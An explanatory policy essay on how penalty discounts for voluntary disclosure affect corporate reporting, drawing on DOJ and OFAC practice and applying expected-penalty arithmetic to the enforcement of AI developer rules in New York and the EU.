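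The US Department of Justice will now decline to charge a company that voluntarily discloses its misconduct, cooperates fully, fixes the problem promptly and has no aggravating circumstances, such as a recent conviction. The company must still give up its profits from the crime. If it reported in good faith but narrowly failed to qualify, it can normally expect an agreement not to prosecute and a fine 50% to 75% below the bottom of the usual range. The policy covers companies, not individuals, according to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy* (2026). The department presents corporate disclosure partly as a way to pursue culpable individuals quickly.

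Two bribery cases from 2016 show the difference disclosure could make under the pilot. General Cable, a wire manufacturer, reported itself and received 50% off the bottom of the range. It still paid a penalty, partly because senior executives had knowingly failed to put proper controls in place. Embraer, the Brazilian aircraft maker, did not report itself and received 20% off, though it had also failed to fix its problems fully.

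The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces US sanctions, can halve the base penalty if a company voluntarily discloses a violation. It generally expects a detailed report within 180 days of the first notice. In the worst cases, the base penalty falls from the legal maximum to half of it, according to JD Supra.

By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, a 50% discount is often too small. A company facing a $10 million fine would pay $5 million if it confessed, so confessing is cheaper only if the chance of being caught is above 50%. A 75% discount lowers that threshold to 25%. Companies that are caught and then cooperate may also receive a discount, which makes waiting more attractive. The Justice Department's 2023 terms allowed up to 75% off for companies that disclosed but did not qualify for a declination, and up to 50% off for those that cooperated without disclosing. With the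 maximum discounts, a $10 million fine would have fallen to $2.5 million for a company that disclosed and $5 million for one that was caught and cooperated, so disclosing was cheaper only if the chance of being caught was above 50%.

*The Disclosure Calculus* (Andrews, Lew and colleagues, 2026) lists what companies weigh in practice, including the chance that the government would never find out and the cost of an investigation of unknown length. Companies also consider the publicity when the department publishes the outcome, which it does even when it decides not to prosecute.

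The evidence that these discounts work is encouraging but limited. Bribery disclosures rose from 13 in the year before the pilot to 22 in its first year, according to Akin Gump's *DOJ Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein Announces FCPA Corporate Enforcement Policy*. The Trusted Professional reported that the department received twice as many disclosures in 2023 as in 2021. Both figures come from officials defending their own policy. The rise from 13 to 22 could be partly chance, and nobody knows how many companies discovered misconduct but didn't report it.

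Other counts suggest that most cases still reach prosecutors without voluntary disclosure. Of the 17 corporate bribery cases the department resolved between January 2016 and late 2017, two were voluntary disclosures under the pilot. Bloomberg Law's *Why Don’t More Companies Disclose Bad Behavior to DOJ?* counted 19 companies that had escaped prosecution through the policy since 2016, against more than 60 criminal enforcement actions. JD Supra reported that a New York University study of bribery cases from 2004 to 2011 found no evidence that disclosure changed penalties. Those cases predate the department's published fixed discounts, and the finding may explain why the department needed them.

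New York could not copy the federal policy unchanged. According to The Washington Times (2026), a disclosure counts as voluntary only if the company was not already required to make it, which would exclude a compulsory incident report. Reports made only to state agencies generally do not qualify either, so telling DIGIT alone would not secure leniency from federal prosecutors.

A state discount on penalties for admitted violations should also cover admissions in compulsory reports, because New York's penalties can make lying cheaper. Suppose a developer has broken its own framework and must publish a report on its compliance. If it admits the violation, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million. If it lies and is caught, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for the violation and, if the court treats the lie as a subsequent violation, up to another $3 million. At these maximum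 penalties, lying carries the lower expected penalty whenever the chance of detection is below 25%.

The attorney general decides which cases to bring, so she could improve this without a new law. If she announced that she would normally seek no more than $100,000 from a developer that admitted a violation before anyone asked, admitting a violation would cost less on average than hiding it once the chance of detection passed 2.5%. She should exclude developers that caused serious harm or kept repeating the same violation, or the discount would let them break the rules for a small penalty.

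### Whether heavy penalties stop companies looking for problems

A developer can't report what it hasn't found, so a heavy fine might discourage it from looking. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its old logs contain a reportable incident, and a 5% chance that outsiders would discover such an incident if it did nothing. The fine is $100 million whether the developer reports the incident late or someone else finds it. Its expected fine would be $20 million if it searched the logs and reported what it found, but only $1 million if it left them alone. Heavy fines could also produce a flood of trivial reports, as they may have done in banking.

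Reducing the penalty for incidents that companies find and report themselves reverses this. If a developer pays nothing for an incident that it discovers and reports promptly, searching its logs costs only the staff time, perhaps $300,000, and saves an expected $1 million in fines. If the fine were only $1 million, not searching would cost an expected $10,000, so the developer would not search. A heavy penalty can therefore encourage searching, provided that companies can avoid it by reporting.

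Regulators also need to penalise companies for failing to check whether their filings are true. The EU's fines cover negligence, and New York's good-faith exception protects a false statement only if it was reasonable, so deliberate ignorance is a poor defence in both places. But it is hard to prove, because most of the evidence is in the developer's own monitoring records.

### Whether a regulator would use its largest sanction

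The Commission might hesitate to fine a major developer $1.5 billion or remove a model that thousands of European businesses use. The developer would probably challenge the decision at the Court of Justice, and its customers would complain about losing the model. A developer that expects officials to back down will take the threat less seriously.

Suppose the chance of detection is 20%, and the developer thinks there is only a 10% chance that the Commission would then impose the full $1.5 billion fine. The expected penalty is $30 million, too little to deter a $100 million gain. If the developer instead expected a $600 million fine with 90% probability after detection, the expected penalty would be $108 million, which is enough. A smaller fine can therefore deter more than a larger one if companies think officials are more likely to impose it.

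The Commission can take several steps short of the maximum fine, so officials don't have to choose between that fine and nothing in the middle of a political argument. It can demand information, evaluate the model, or accept commitments from the company and make them binding. It can also reopen a closed case if the company breaks those commitments or turns out to have supplied misleading information. The Commission says it has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine, and that each formal request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

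Publishing the method for calculating fines would also help, as OFAC does with its base amounts. If the published fine for an uncorrected false statement is normally 1% of turnover, an official who wants to charge a favoured company less has to explain why. New York can use its maximum penalties with less risk, because a $1 million fine would not threaten any company on its register. It could seek that fine for every deliberate false statement, but it would need much higher limits to make the largest developers worry about the money.
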